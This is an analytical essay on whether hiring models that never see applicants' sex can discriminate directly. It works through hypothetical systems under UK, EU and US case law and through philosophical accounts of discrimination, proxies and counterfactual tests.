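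An employer's good reasons for adopting a model are no defence if sex was a reason for rejecting an applicant. In the Birmingham schools case, Lord Goff warned that an employer could otherwise excuse discrimination by citing its customers' preferences or a wish to save money. An employer might plausibly automate recruitment for either reason.

### The electricity meters in a Roma district

Kelly-Lyth notes that the EU's Court of Justice has been less explicit than the UK courts that direct discrimination covers unconscious bias. But in *CHEZ* (2015) it considered a company that may have acted on a stereotype. CHEZ supplied electricity in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In a mostly Roma district, it fixed the meters to pylons six to seven metres above the ground, supposedly to prevent tampering. In other districts, it put them below two metres, where customers could read them. Anelia Nikolova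 ran a shop in the Roma district but was not Roma. The court allowed her to rely on the law because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours and blamed it on their ethnic origin (judgment published by the Open Society Justice Initiative, 2018).

EU Law Analysis (2015) explains that CHEZ's practice of raising the meters was direct discrimination if the residents' ethnicity was the reason for it, for example if CHEZ had selected districts because Roma people lived there. In earlier proceedings, the company had blamed the tampering mainly on Roma people. The Court thought such statements could indicate that the practice was based on ethnic stereotypes. It also noted that the company had raised the meters of everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered with them. The Bulgarian court never had to settle the question because the company agreed before judgment to move the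 meters to an acceptable height, according to Open Society Foundations.

The district was an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, as Ms Nikolova's case showed, but this did not rule out direct discrimination. That helps the woman in System B. However, the Court was considering a choice made by people at the company. Suppose CHEZ had instead trained a model on reports of tampering, and the model had picked out the same district by its location. If the reports accurately reflected tampering across the town, ethnicity might have played no part. If inspectors had looked for tampering mainly where Roma people lived, their prejudice would have shaped the data, but it is unclear whether a court would treat that prejudice as the company's reason.

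### Whose reasons count when a model decides

Past recruiters supply the labels, a developer chooses the data and the target, and an employer uses the model. Kelly-Lyth argues that the employer should answer for an automated decision as it would for one made under a paper scoring scheme. The EU directives state only that there shall be no discrimination, and do not require a culpable individual. Australian law, by contrast, requires a "person" to engage in the discriminatory treatment, and Kelly-Lyth cites Sheard's suggestion that a fully automated decision may not meet this requirement. But making the employer responsible for a decision does not establish that sex was the reason for it, which is harder to show.

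A developer's choices sometimes reveal the reason for a decision. *Counterfactual fairness* discusses an Italian case about a food delivery platform whose algorithm lowered riders' rankings for missing work. The platform used a simulation to avoid penalising riders for accidents during working hours and technical failures. The court concluded that the platform could also have taken other causes of absence into account, including strikes, and had deliberately chosen not to. It still treated the ranking as indirect discrimination, because choosing to ignore why people are absent is different from choosing a rule in order to punish strikers.

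A manager who reviews an algorithm's scores adds her own reasons to the decision. Kleinberg et al. point out in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that proper regulation would make it possible to see exactly when people overrode the algorithm. If a manager overrides low scores for men but not for women, a tribunal can draw the usual inferences about her. If she always follows the scores, her own reasons explain very little about the decisions.

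A court could also treat the model as the decision-maker. A model has no motives, but Lord Phillips defined the grounds of a decision as the facts that determined it, and facts determine a model's decisions. This is of limited help to the claimant, because the facts that determine System B's decisions are the score and the feature, and neither is sex. A court that stopped there would still have to ask whether the feature stands in for sex. To show that sex was a reason, the claimant has to explain how the feature acquired its weight.

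### The argument that bias passes from labels to model

Suppose one of the old recruiters had rejected the woman with 65 because of an unconscious preference for men. Under *Nagarajan*, that would be direct discrimination. Now suppose the employer trains a model to imitate that recruiter's decisions, and the model rejects her because of a pattern that the recruiter's preference left in the records. It would be strange if replacing the recruiter with an imitation gave the employer a new defence. Kelly-Lyth, who developed this argument with Adams-Prassl and Binns in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, concludes that a model that learns from biased past decisions to favour one group's traits has the equivalent of implicit bias. The law should therefore treat it as direct discrimination.

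Evidence of this kind of bias may be easier to find in a model than in a person, because an expert can inspect the model's training data but nobody can inspect all the experiences that shaped a manager's judgement. Atkinson (2020) argues in *Automated management, digital discrimination, and the Equality Act 2010* that biased training data should be enough to shift the burden of proof in UK law, because the model will probably reproduce the bias. The employer would then have to prove that the treatment was in no sense whatsoever based on sex, which is difficult with a model that nobody can explain. Atkinson also thinks that a court could infer discrimination if someone had already proved the same technology discriminatory elsewhere. He suggests more cautiously that general evidence of bias in automated systems might be enough, but that seems doubtful, since UK courts require facts that point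 to discrimination in the particular case.

The employer's best reply is that it knew nothing about the recruiters' bias. A UK case, *CLFIS (UK) Ltd v Reynolds* (2015), partly supports this reply. An insurer had ended its contract with its chief medical officer, who was 73, after a manager received critical information about her from colleagues. The Court of Appeal held that the manager's decision was not age discrimination if her age had not influenced him, even if it had influenced the colleagues. She could instead bring a claim about what the colleagues had done. The woman in System B cannot bring a similar claim, because the earlier recruiters made decisions only about other people, perhaps years before she applied.

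A court would have good grounds for distinguishing *Reynolds*, though no UK court appears to have considered them in a case about a model. The manager in *Reynolds* could weigh what he heard and reject it, whereas nobody reviews the case of an applicant whom System B turns down. The Court of Appeal was also concerned that an innocent manager might become personally liable, which would not happen if only the employer were liable.

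Labels also combine the choices of many people. Suppose five recruiters each handled a fifth of the applicants, and three of them required women to score 70 while the other two required 60 from everyone. Of the 100 women who scored between 60 and 70, the recruiters rejected 60 and hired 40. A model with System A's perfect feature but no record of who handled each application will reject all 100, because that matches more of the past decisions than hiring them all. That includes 40 women whose counterparts the recruiters hired. If only two of the five recruiters had been biased, they would have rejected 40 of these women, and the model would hire all 100.

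Training on biased decisions can therefore make a model more biased than the recruiters were as a group, or remove the bias altogether. The argument still stands, but the claimant needs evidence that the model applies the higher standard, as well as evidence about the labels. An employer should be able to answer Atkinson's inference with test results showing that the model does not apply that standard. The most direct test is to retrain the model on corrected labels, with everyone who scored at least 60 marked as hired. If the penalty on the feature then disappears, it came from the recruiters' treatment of women.

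Correcting the labels is harder when nobody knows what a fair result would have been. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that predicts sales and favours slow speech, which is more common among men. Slow speakers may really sell more, but perhaps only because clients prefer men. Clients' preferences do not excuse an employer for choosing men, and she suggests that using such a model for promotions could be direct discrimination. Yet no recruiter was biased here and the sales figures are accurate, though the clients' prejudice affected the outcome the model was trained to predict. If that is enough for direct discrimination, many labels are suspect, because prejudice affects pay, promotion, arrests and much else that employers and public bodies try to predict.

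The weaker version of System B shows the same danger. Its higher cutoff still comes from the recruiters' treatment of women, but 40 men as well as 60 women lose jobs because of it. As the link between the feature and sex weakens, it becomes harder to say that the model is rejecting people for being women, even though the rule has the same origin. If a court looked only at where a penalty came from, it would treat many ordinary cases of indirect discrimination as direct, and employers would lose the chance to justify their rules.

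The argument is most convincing when the labels are people's decisions on the same question the model now answers, and there is evidence that both the people and the model applied a double standard. Even then, courts would have to extend a doctrine about unconscious human bias to a system that has no mind. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth themselves later turned, with Weerts, to discrimination by inherently linked criteria, which they describe as the most likely form of direct discrimination by algorithms.

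### Intent in the United States

American courts require intent for disparate treatment, but not malice. Harned and Wallach explain in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* that an employer's policy of openly classifying people by race or sex is itself direct evidence of intent. This is true even if the motive was benign or the classification was only part of the reason for the decision. A blind model contains no such classification, so the claimant normally has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as statistical patterns or the events leading up to a decision. For example, the Duke Power Company introduced new tests on the day Title VII took effect, and that timing could support an inference of intent.

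An employer usually knows, or could find out, that its model selects fewer women. The leading case on whether such knowledge proves discriminatory purpose is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every military veteran who qualified for a civil service job above every non-veteran, and more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest mark for one post but was ranked behind five male veterans. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, even though the legislators must have known that it would keep women out of many jobs. It held that discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

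*Feeney* was a constitutional case, but Harned and Wallach say that intentional discrimination under Title VII involves a similar analysis. The Court accepted that when harm to a group is inevitable, a judge may infer that the decision-maker wanted it. It did not draw that inference in *Feeney*, because rewarding veterans was a legitimate aim and the rule also disadvantaged many men. An employer that keeps System B because it predicts well can similarly argue that it has a legitimate aim.

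That answer fails if the employer chose a proxy in order to exclude a group. Harned and Wallach quote Grimmelmann and Westreich, who argue that someone who infers race from a postcode and then selects by it is doing the same thing in two steps as someone who selects by race directly. Harned and Wallach apply this to an employer that rejects everyone from postcodes where the median income is below the poverty line, and expect that a claimant could easily show that the stated reason is a pretext. That is too confident, because the employer may have adopted the rule out of prejudice against poor people, which Title VII does not forbid. The racial effect would then support a disparate impact claim, but *Feeney* would be an obstacle to proving intent.

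It is harder to say whether an employer shows intent by keeping a model after learning of its disparity. The vendor Evolv built a system for Xerox in which the distance between a person's home and the office helped predict how long they would stay. Xerox realised that this distance could reflect race because it depended on where applicants lived, and the input was removed. If Xerox had kept the input to reduce staff turnover, its knowledge of the racial effect would not by itself have been enough to show intent under *Feeney*.

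Stanford AI Lab takes a stricter view in a blog post based on US government manuals. It counts an employer's failure to act as direct evidence of motive if the employer knew or should have known that its employees' practices were discriminatory. It suggests that a company might provide such evidence by building a hiring tool on a language model it knows to contain stereotypes. But its example of failing to act is an employer that ignores sexual harassment, which is already unlawful discrimination. Knowing that a language model contains stereotypes falls well short of knowing that it rejects people because of their race.

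What the employer learned therefore matters a good deal. If an audit of System B reports only that it hired 390 men and 310 women, the gap could have an innocent cause, and the employer might reasonably look for one. If the audit shows that the model hires 90% of men but only 10% of women among applicants scoring between 60 and 70, and traces this difference to the old recruiters, the employer knows that it is enforcing a double standard. Keeping the model would still not prove that the employer wanted fewer women, but a jury could more easily infer it, especially if the employer had no good explanation.

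The past recruiters' motives are unlikely to supply the missing intent. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about bias against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable for an unbiased manager's decision if a biased supervisor caused it, but the supervisor must have intended that kind of action against the employee. Recruiters who rejected women years ago did not intend any action against an applicant they had never heard of.

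### Whether rules about mental states suit machines

Harned and Wallach warn that stretching laws written for people to cover machines can harm the people those laws protect. Their example is blinding, or hiding sex or race from the decision-maker, which works reasonably well with human judges. In the 1970s and 1980s, orchestras began to hold auditions behind screens. When judges realised they could hear women's shoes, they put down carpet or asked candidates to take their shoes off. Blinding a model works less well, because a model can combine many more clues than a listener can, and it also makes the bias harder to find and correct. Yet blinding is the safer course for an employer under American law, because a model that openly uses race is direct evidence against the employer, even if the purpose is to reduce bias.

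System A's perfect feature illustrates their point. An employer that uses it rejects the same women as one that openly sets a higher cutoff for women, but it can say that it never classified anyone by sex. A doctrine that treats these two employers differently rewards the less transparent one.

One reply is that a court can ask why people chose the target, the data and the features, and why they kept the model in use, without having to find a mental state in the model. This works well when someone made a deliberate choice, but System B can emerge without one. Kelly-Lyth replies instead that the reasons behind human decisions were always hard to trace, and that automation has made the difficulty more visible. She is right that human bias raises the same questions, though *Reynolds* suggests that existing law does not resolve all of them in the claimant's favour.

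The warning also applies less strongly in the UK, where employers are under less legal pressure to withhold protected characteristics from a model. And American claimants who cannot prove intent may still be able to claim disparate impact, which Harned and Wallach leave aside.

Their own solution is to use race during training to reduce bias, but to withhold it when the model makes decisions. They argue that this resembles the audits employers already conduct, but concede that the model could still amount to disparate treatment if it relied on proxies unrelated to the job. The hair-length experiment by Lipton and colleagues shows that models trained this way can rely on such proxies.

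### Systems A and B in the three legal systems

The UK, the EU and the United States largely agree about an employer that deliberately picks a feature to keep women out, but they differ most when the employer doesn't know about the pattern its model has learned.

| | UK direct discrimination | EU direct discrimination | US disparate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, employer unaware | Probably, because the feature corresponds exactly to sex | Probably, for the same reason | Probably not, unless the court regards the feature as sex under another name |
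| System B, employer unaware | Uncertain; *Reynolds* favours the employer | Uncertain; *CHEZ* gives the claimant some help | Probably not |
| System B, employer learns of the double standard and keeps the model | Stronger claim, but unsettled | Stronger claim, but unsettled | Possible evidence of intent, but not conclusive |
| System B, employer chose the feature to exclude women | Yes | Yes | Yes |

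In the UK and the EU, a claimant against System A hardly needs the argument about labels, because she can rely on the criterion itself. The argument about labels would help her if the feature were a turn of phrase that happened to appear in every woman's application, since the recruiters' bias would explain why the model penalised it. In the United States, a perfect match between the feature and sex does not by itself prove intent. A court may well see an open classification by sex if the feature is the title "Ms", but if it is an obscure combination of words that nobody at the employer had noticed, she will probably have to claim disparate impact.

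For System B, a UK claimant must persuade a tribunal that the recruiters' bias was still a reason for her rejection even though the employer was unaware of it. An EU claimant can point out that *CHEZ* involved an imperfect proxy and a possible stereotype, but she still has to show that sex determined the decision. A claimant whose argument fails can claim only indirect discrimination.

The ten men whom System B rejects could make the same argument. In the EU, they could compare themselves with Ms Nikolova, who suffered because of her neighbours' ethnicity. In the UK, they could rely on the rule that protects someone whom the decision-maker wrongly takes to have a characteristic, although nobody took them for women. If the women's direct claim succeeds because the model imitates recruiters who penalised women, it is hard to see why a claim by men who suffered the same penalty should not succeed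 too.

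## What philosophical accounts say about a learner that never sees the group

What makes an act direct discrimination is separate from what makes it wrong. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, gives the example of a law that sets the minimum driving age at sixteen. It treats people differently because of their age, but hardly anyone thinks it wrongs fifteen-year-olds. Conversely, System C applies one cutoff to everyone but may wrong women badly if the score underrates them. The distinction is useful for a blind model because most accounts of directness assume a human mind, while some accounts of wrongness do not.

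The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts by defining discrimination generically as disadvantaging someone because of a trait she has. Most of the disagreement about what makes discrimination direct concerns the word "because".

### Accounts that require a thought about the group

Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) defends the view that an employer disadvantages a woman because of her sex only if he represents her as a woman and that is among his reasons for the treatment. Her sex need not be the main reason, and he need not dislike women. An employer who dismisses a woman because he expects women of her age to take maternity leave discriminates by sex, even if all he wants is a full staff.

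According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eidelson has two arguments for this view. First, it keeps acts that come from hatred or similar attitudes central to the concept of discrimination, as common sense does. Second, it keeps the concept from becoming too broad. If a worse outcome for a group were enough to count as discrimination, a government that failed to increase funding for middle schools would discriminate against every disadvantaged group whose children lost opportunities as a result.

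On this view, none of the three hiring systems discriminates directly, as long as nobody at the employer knows what the feature reveals. This is because the formula has no thoughts, and the employer has none about any applicant's sex.

Unconscious bias is the hardest case for the view. Hellman imagines Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a factor but, without noticing, sees a Black candidate as less qualified because of his race. If only the reasons Jack recognises count, he has not discriminated by race, which is hard to accept. Eidelson replies that a representation can work as a tacit reason. This implies that Jack did discriminate by race, but also that discrimination does not require awareness of the reason, which matters when the decision is made by a model.

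Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, reject two common ways of telling them apart, by whether the discrimination was intentional and by whether the criterion mentions a protected characteristic. They propose that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards her protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. The old recruiters discriminated in this way against the women they rejected. An employer that uses System A or B without knowing about the pattern does not, and neither does one that uses System C.

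*Dekker* poses a difficulty for this proposal. In that case, a training centre turned down a pregnant applicant because of the cost. The centre regarded her pregnancy as a reason against hiring her, but it might have hired another woman. A defender of the proposal could reply that pregnancy is so closely linked to sex that counting her pregnancy against her is counting her sex against her. But this reply relies on the link between the criterion and sex rather than on what the centre had in mind, and a claimant against System A could make the same argument.

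### Accounts on which membership explains the treatment

Other philosophers hold that it is enough if a person's group explains why she fared worse, regardless of what anyone thought. Hellman's version of this view easily covers Jack's case, since the candidate's race caused the lower assessment. She argues that proxy cases only add a causal step, in which sex influences whether an applicant has the feature and the feature influences the decision.

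This account includes System C as well as Systems A and B. If women score lower because employers gave them less training, their sex helps to explain why they miss the cutoff. The account therefore needs a further test to separate direct from indirect discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws one from the work of Sophia Moreau, for whom discrimination is direct if the explanation passes through a representation of the person's trait, and indirect if it does not. Whether a model discriminates directly then depends on whether anything inside it counts as such a representation.

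Eidelson objects that explanations have no natural stopping point. Suppose a landlord turns away a tenant because of the tenant's religion, which she learned from her parents, who learned it from theirs. The grandparents' teaching helps to explain the refusal, but it would be strange to say that the landlord refused her because of what her grandparents taught. A defender can accept that the refusal has many causes and say that only a few of them matter in discrimination law. This reply works better for the landlord example than for the middle school example, where the disadvantage does fall on protected groups. There the defender has to accept a very wide concept of discrimination and rely on justification to excuse the harmless cases.

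Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen wrote *Born Free and Equal?*, a standard work on discrimination. His general definition of discrimination covers treating someone worse because she has, or is believed to have, some feature. In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that important types of algorithmic discrimination fit neither of the usual categories, and call them "non-direct". For example, in a world where every woman is shorter than every man, a height rule would not represent anybody as a woman, so it does not seem direct. But it would select exactly as a rule about sex would, so calling it indirect seems wrong too.

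System A fits this description, and System C does not. System B is less clear, because the argument from a perfect match does not apply to a feature that ten per cent of men share. The category describes the puzzle well, but it does not help a court choose between two claims with different defences.

### Equal treatment that puts a group at a disadvantage

Another approach is to define indirect discrimination first. Thomsen (2015), in *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, imagines a factory owner who installs assembly belts that only people at least 175 centimetres tall can use, and fires everyone shorter. With typical northern European heights, about 92 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men would lose their jobs. If the factory had 15 women and 15 men, there would be a 30 per cent chance that no woman kept her job.

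Thomsen concludes that indirect discrimination is best understood as equal treatment that disadvantages people because of their group membership. The owner's case could also be described as different treatment of short people, many of whom happen to be women, but defining indirect discrimination that way would not cover every case. Thomsen also describes hospitals that treat all patients alike by assigning doctors without regard to sex. Some members of religious minorities then refuse treatment or feel shamed by it.

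System C is a clear example, since everyone needs 60 points and women are less likely to have them. Systems A and B are harder to place because each applies a single formula to all applicants, but people with the same score can need different scores to be hired.

The obvious objection is that almost any rule can be described as equal treatment. "Women need 70 and men need 60" is also one rule for everybody. Thomsen concedes that the definition does not cleanly separate the two forms of discrimination. He considers three extra conditions, about relevance, protected groups and intentions, and finds that none of them solves the problem. For the hiring systems, one could reply that candidates must be treated equally with respect to whatever ought to decide who is hired. If the score measures merit, Systems A and B treat equally good candidates unequally. But if the feature is also evidence of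 merit, the employer will deny that the candidates were equally good, so the reply depends on a prior judgement about what matters for the job.

### Whether a learned variable can treat someone as a woman

Suppose a model scores CVs and, partway through its calculations, produces a number that is high for women and low for men. A high number lowers the applicant's score. Nobody designed this step or knows that it exists. When the model lowers a woman's score in this way, does it treat her as a woman?

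The number works much like Jack's perception of race, which also responds to cues, changes his judgement and escapes his notice. If a tacit representation is enough in his case, the fact that nobody is aware of the number does not excuse the model. The remaining difference is that Jack is an agent for whom things count as reasons. Hellman thinks that machine-learning systems have no reasons of their own in that sense, although she leaves open whether some of their processes are similar enough to deserve the same treatment.

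It is also unclear what the number represents. In System A, "woman" and "has the feature" describe exactly the same people, so the match alone cannot show whether the model responds to sex or to something that coincides with it. A variable that responds to many different signs of sex, even outside hiring, would be better evidence. The direction that Karvonen and Marks found in language models meets this standard for race, since they derived it from unrelated texts and it still affected hiring decisions. System A's feature does not meet it because it is only a single column in a table. There is therefore a stronger case for saying that some language models treat someone as a woman than for saying that a simple formula with a perfect proxy does, even though the formula may be more accurate about her sex.

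The answer may instead lie in how the variable came to matter. Hellman sorts existing accounts of proxies into three families:

- **Statistical accounts.** Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz regard an input as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Their example is membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, which helps a life insurer only because it reveals the members' genes.
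- **Historical accounts.** Gabbrielle Johnson holds that an input is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of events that began with discrimination against the group. The input does not have to correlate with the group today.
- **Intentional accounts.** An input is a proxy only if someone chose it in order to select by the protected trait, as in the American *Feeney* case.

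On both the statistical and historical accounts, the feature in System B is a proxy for sex. The old recruiters looked only at score and sex, so once both are known, the feature doesn't help further in predicting whom they hired. It is predictive only because it correlates with sex and the recruiters discriminated by sex. This is true even in the weaker version of System B, where 600 women and 400 men have the feature. On an intentional account, none of the systems contains a proxy unless someone planned it.

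Each family also misses cases that look like proxies. A postcode can exclude Black borrowers and still predict repayment after one controls for race, because it also reflects income and wealth. Prince and Schwarcz's account therefore leaves it out. Johnson's account has trouble with the support group, because people might join it even in a society that had never mistreated them. Hellman concludes that no fact about the word "proxy" can decide between these accounts. The underlying question is whether a decision based on the input should face the same demands as one based on the protected trait itself, and the answer depends on why the law protects the trait.

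### Harm

The simplest answer to that question is that discrimination hurts people. Lippert-Rasmussen's version gives extra weight to people who are already badly off. Single acts may do little damage, but together they hold a group back, so discrimination against disadvantaged groups tends to be worse.

Such an account compares results. Systems A and B do harm through the higher cutoff, and the losses of the men whom System B rejects also count, though perhaps less. System C has the widest gap, and if managers' low opinion of women explains it, System C does more harm than A or B. If the women really are less likely to succeed, the employer may weigh the costs of hiring more of them against the benefit to them.

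The best-known objection to the harm account is that discrimination can be wrong without being harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who fires a woman out of sexism but gives a convincing false reason. She finds a better-paid job, nobody discovers his motive, and women as a group are no worse off. He still seems to have wronged her. One reply from the account's defenders is that he has a bad character but did nothing impermissible. Richard Arneson suggests another, that people should follow a rule against discrimination even when breaking it would be harmless, because general obedience to the rule prevents harm.

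The objection is much weaker when a blind model makes the decision. If System A rejects a woman who starts a better job elsewhere the next day, there is no sexist employer whose attitude could explain why the rejection was wrong, so anyone who still thinks it wronged her needs a different explanation.

### Disrespect

Eidelson explains the disrespect as a failure to take someone's interests as seriously as those of others. Larry Alexander had earlier attributed it to a false belief that some people have lower moral worth. Lippert-Rasmussen tested Alexander's view by imagining two scientists who perform painful experiments on animals, assuming that animals have the same moral status as humans. One scientist wrongly believes that they do not, while the other knows that they do and experiments anyway. The scientist with the false belief does not seem more disrespectful than the other. On Eidelson's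 account both are disrespectful, because both give the animals' interests too little weight.

A model does not weigh interests, so any disrespect has to come from people. The old recruiters showed disrespect when they held women to a higher standard. The employer shows it if it learns what System A or B does and keeps the system because it cares less about women's careers. So would an employer that ignored evidence that System C's score underrates women.

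Critics reply that motives affect how much we blame someone, but not whether the act was permissible. Rescuing a drowning person for a reward, for example, is still permissible. T. M. Scanlon, who defends this general principle, makes an exception for discrimination. An employer may have wide freedom to dismiss people, but an otherwise permissible dismissal can be wrong precisely because the employer dismissed someone for being a woman.

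This exception does not cover cases where nobody had such a reason. Moreau's earlier work offers a way to extend the idea of disrespect to those cases by treating indirect discrimination as a kind of negligence. An employer that adopts a rule without asking whether it unjustifiably harms women fails to give their interests equal weight, even if it never thinks about women. An employer that never tests its model fits this description, whichever of the three systems it uses.

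### Demeaning treatment and compounded injustice

Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that whether discrimination is wrong depends on the public meaning of the act. Rejecting people whose surnames begin with a certain letter may be foolish, but it does not demean them. Rejecting women can demean them because of how employers have treated women in the past and the power employers hold over applicants. The employer's intention is irrelevant, and so is whether the applicant felt insulted.

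In her 2025 paper she applies this to proxies. She argues that an input should count as sex if sex is causally related to it and using it expresses much the same thing as using sex would. One example is a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. Everyone understands what it means to exclude these graduates, so in her view the model should face the same demands as one that uses sex openly. She finds postcodes in lending a less clear case. They differ greatly from race, but people still associate them with the history of lenders who refused to serve Black neighbourhoods.

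On this account, the difference between 90 and 100 per cent does not matter. If System B's feature is membership of a women's professional network, using it is demeaning even though a few men belong. If System A's feature is an obscure pattern of punctuation that all the women happen to share, using it may express nothing, though every applicant it excludes is a woman. It is hard to believe that an excluded woman's complaint should depend on whether the public would recognise the pattern.

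Eidelson objects more generally that social meaning has no moral weight of its own. A tourist who innocently says a word that turns out to be a slur does nothing wrong unless it hurts someone or he should have known better. Andrea Sangiovanni replies that demeaning treatment can harm a person in a distinctive way, by denying her recognition of an identity she values. This reply is good for a woman who knows why the model marked her down, but weaker for someone who receives only a standard rejection.

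Hellman instead argues that indirect discrimination is wrong when a decision compounds injustice, meaning that it builds on an earlier injustice and makes it worse. An employer does this by selecting on education after discrimination has kept a minority out of good schools. System C compounds injustice if the women's scores are lower because employers denied them training. Systems A and B also compound injustice, because they turn the recruiters' past discrimination into new rejections. They can be wrong for this reason even if the feature has no public meaning. Some philosophers object that a group's disadvantage can matter whether or not earlier discrimination caused it. Hellman's account does not cover disadvantage that discrimination did not cause, but someone who accepts the account can still object to it on other grounds, such as harm.

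### Subordination and lost freedom

In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Moreau holds that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, which can happen in three ways. Discrimination can help keep a group in a lower social position. It can deny people the freedom to make choices about their lives without constantly having to count a trait such as their sex as a disadvantage. Or it can deny them a basic good, something they need to be, and be seen as, full members of society.

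All three could apply to any of the hiring systems. A model that rejects qualified women can help keep men in the better jobs, whether it uses a second cutoff or a biased score. If women learn that it penalises membership of a women's society, they may leave the society off their CVs or avoid joining one, which limits their freedom in Moreau's sense. For someone who has been unemployed for years, work may be a basic good. The ten men whom System B rejects cannot complain that it keeps men in a lower position, but one of them might complain that he has lost a basic good.

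Some critics think that Moreau's three wrongs are all forms of one, subordination. They argue that having to think about one's sex before every choice seems unjust mainly when society already treats women as inferior, and that exclusion from a basic good matters because it lowers a person's standing. Moreau answers that each wrong can occur without the others. Even if the critics are right, the verdicts on the hiring systems would hardly change, because subordination alone could make all three systems wrongful.

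### Where the label does no moral work

| Account | Systems A and B | System C | Does the label matter morally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Wrong if women's losses outweigh the benefits | The same, with possibly larger losses | No |
| Disrespect (Eidelson) | Wrong if someone gives women's interests too little weight | The same | Yes, because only direct discrimination is discrimination proper |
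| Demeaning treatment and compounded injustice (Hellman) | Demeaning if the feature has a meaning like that of sex; also compounds the recruiters' injustice | Compounds injustice if earlier injustice lowered the scores | Yes, because the two forms are different wrongs |
| Subordination and unfreedom (Moreau) | Wrong if women lose standing, freedom or a basic good | The same | No |

In *Moreau on Discrimination* (2020), Lippert-Rasmussen praises Moreau for explaining how both direct and indirect discrimination can be wrong. In *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?*, Cossette-Lefebvre also starts from the ideal of social equality and combines structural disadvantage with negligence.

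Eidelson sees the ban on indirect discrimination as a sensible social policy that makes powerful bodies such as employers open up opportunities to groups that lack them. But if the ban is only a social policy, a woman rejected by System C has not suffered discrimination in the full moral sense, even if a court calls her rejection discrimination.

On the harm and subordination accounts, a woman's moral complaint is no more serious because the discrimination was direct. Lawmakers may still have good reasons, such as making the rules predictable, to give employers a defence only to indirect claims, but they cannot simply assume that direct discrimination is morally worse.

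### "The same person, but a man"

Many tests of discrimination depend on what would have happened to a woman if she had been a man. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described such a test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is not something one can change on its own.

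A standard example comes from the 1970s, when the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it disappeared within departments. Researchers who study cause and effect draw this as a diagram with arrows from sex to choice of department and from both to admission. To isolate direct discrimination, they imagine that everyone applies to the same department and then imagine switching the applicants' sex.

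This works only if one can change an arrow without disturbing the others, an assumption called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say modularity treats sex as a bodily trait, like having a size 8 foot, that then affects the outside world. They argue that many of these supposed effects, such as which subjects people think suitable for women, are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society. These social facts also make sex discrimination worse than meanness about a physical feature. Someone who removes them and changes only the bodily trait is no longer testing for discrimination against women.

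If only the applicant's sex changes, a blind model always passes the test, because sex is not among its inputs. The table shows how many rejected women each system would have hired as men, depending on what else changes. In the second row, each woman loses the feature, since the typical man doesn't have it. In the third, she also gets the score of a man who ranks as high among the men as she does among the women.

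| What changes | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sex and the feature | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Sex, the feature and the score | 100 | 90 | 150 |

The second row yields something like direct discrimination, and the third adds the indirect kind. But the test does not determine which row to use. Hu has made a similar point about a woman whose boss fires her for refusing his advances. He would still have fired her if she had been a man he was attracted to, but not if changing her sex had also ended the attraction. Choosing between these versions requires already knowing whether being fired for refusing his advances counts as being fired because of her sex.

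### What the critique does to the idea of a proxy

If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, some inputs that look like proxies for a trait are parts of the trait rather than separate things that stand in for it. In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2022) argues that a theory of race as socially constructed can be used to determine when a decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race. On such a theory, a model that relies on certain patterns associated with being Black is using race, even though nobody entered race as an input.

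American courts once reasoned similarly about citizenship. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes a case in which judges asked whether a high-caste Hindu born in Punjab was white. The wording of their question suggests that they treated caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace as evidence of race, or perhaps as part of it.

Like a low threshold for proxies, this argument could make too many rules count as direct discrimination. One could say that working part-time is part of what it means to be a woman in many societies, so every rule about part-time work is a rule about sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not regard every correlation as part of the category, but someone has to decide which correlations belong to it.

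Hellman thinks lawyers can avoid some of these disputes. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, the refusal should face the same demands whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of it. She accepts that this will not settle every case, since some features might be part of a group's social identity without counting as proxies on her account.

### Defences of counterfactual tests

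One reply to the critique comes from *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), which agrees that race and sex are social constructs and concludes that researchers who change the protected characteristic should also change the other traits it influences. This answers the complaint that the test treats sex as an isolated switch, but researchers still need a causal diagram to decide what changes, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the mistake lies there. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which researchers ask what earlier conditions would have had to be different for the person to have the other trait, rather than switching the trait directly. This avoids the assumption of modularity, although researchers still have to choose among many possible histories.

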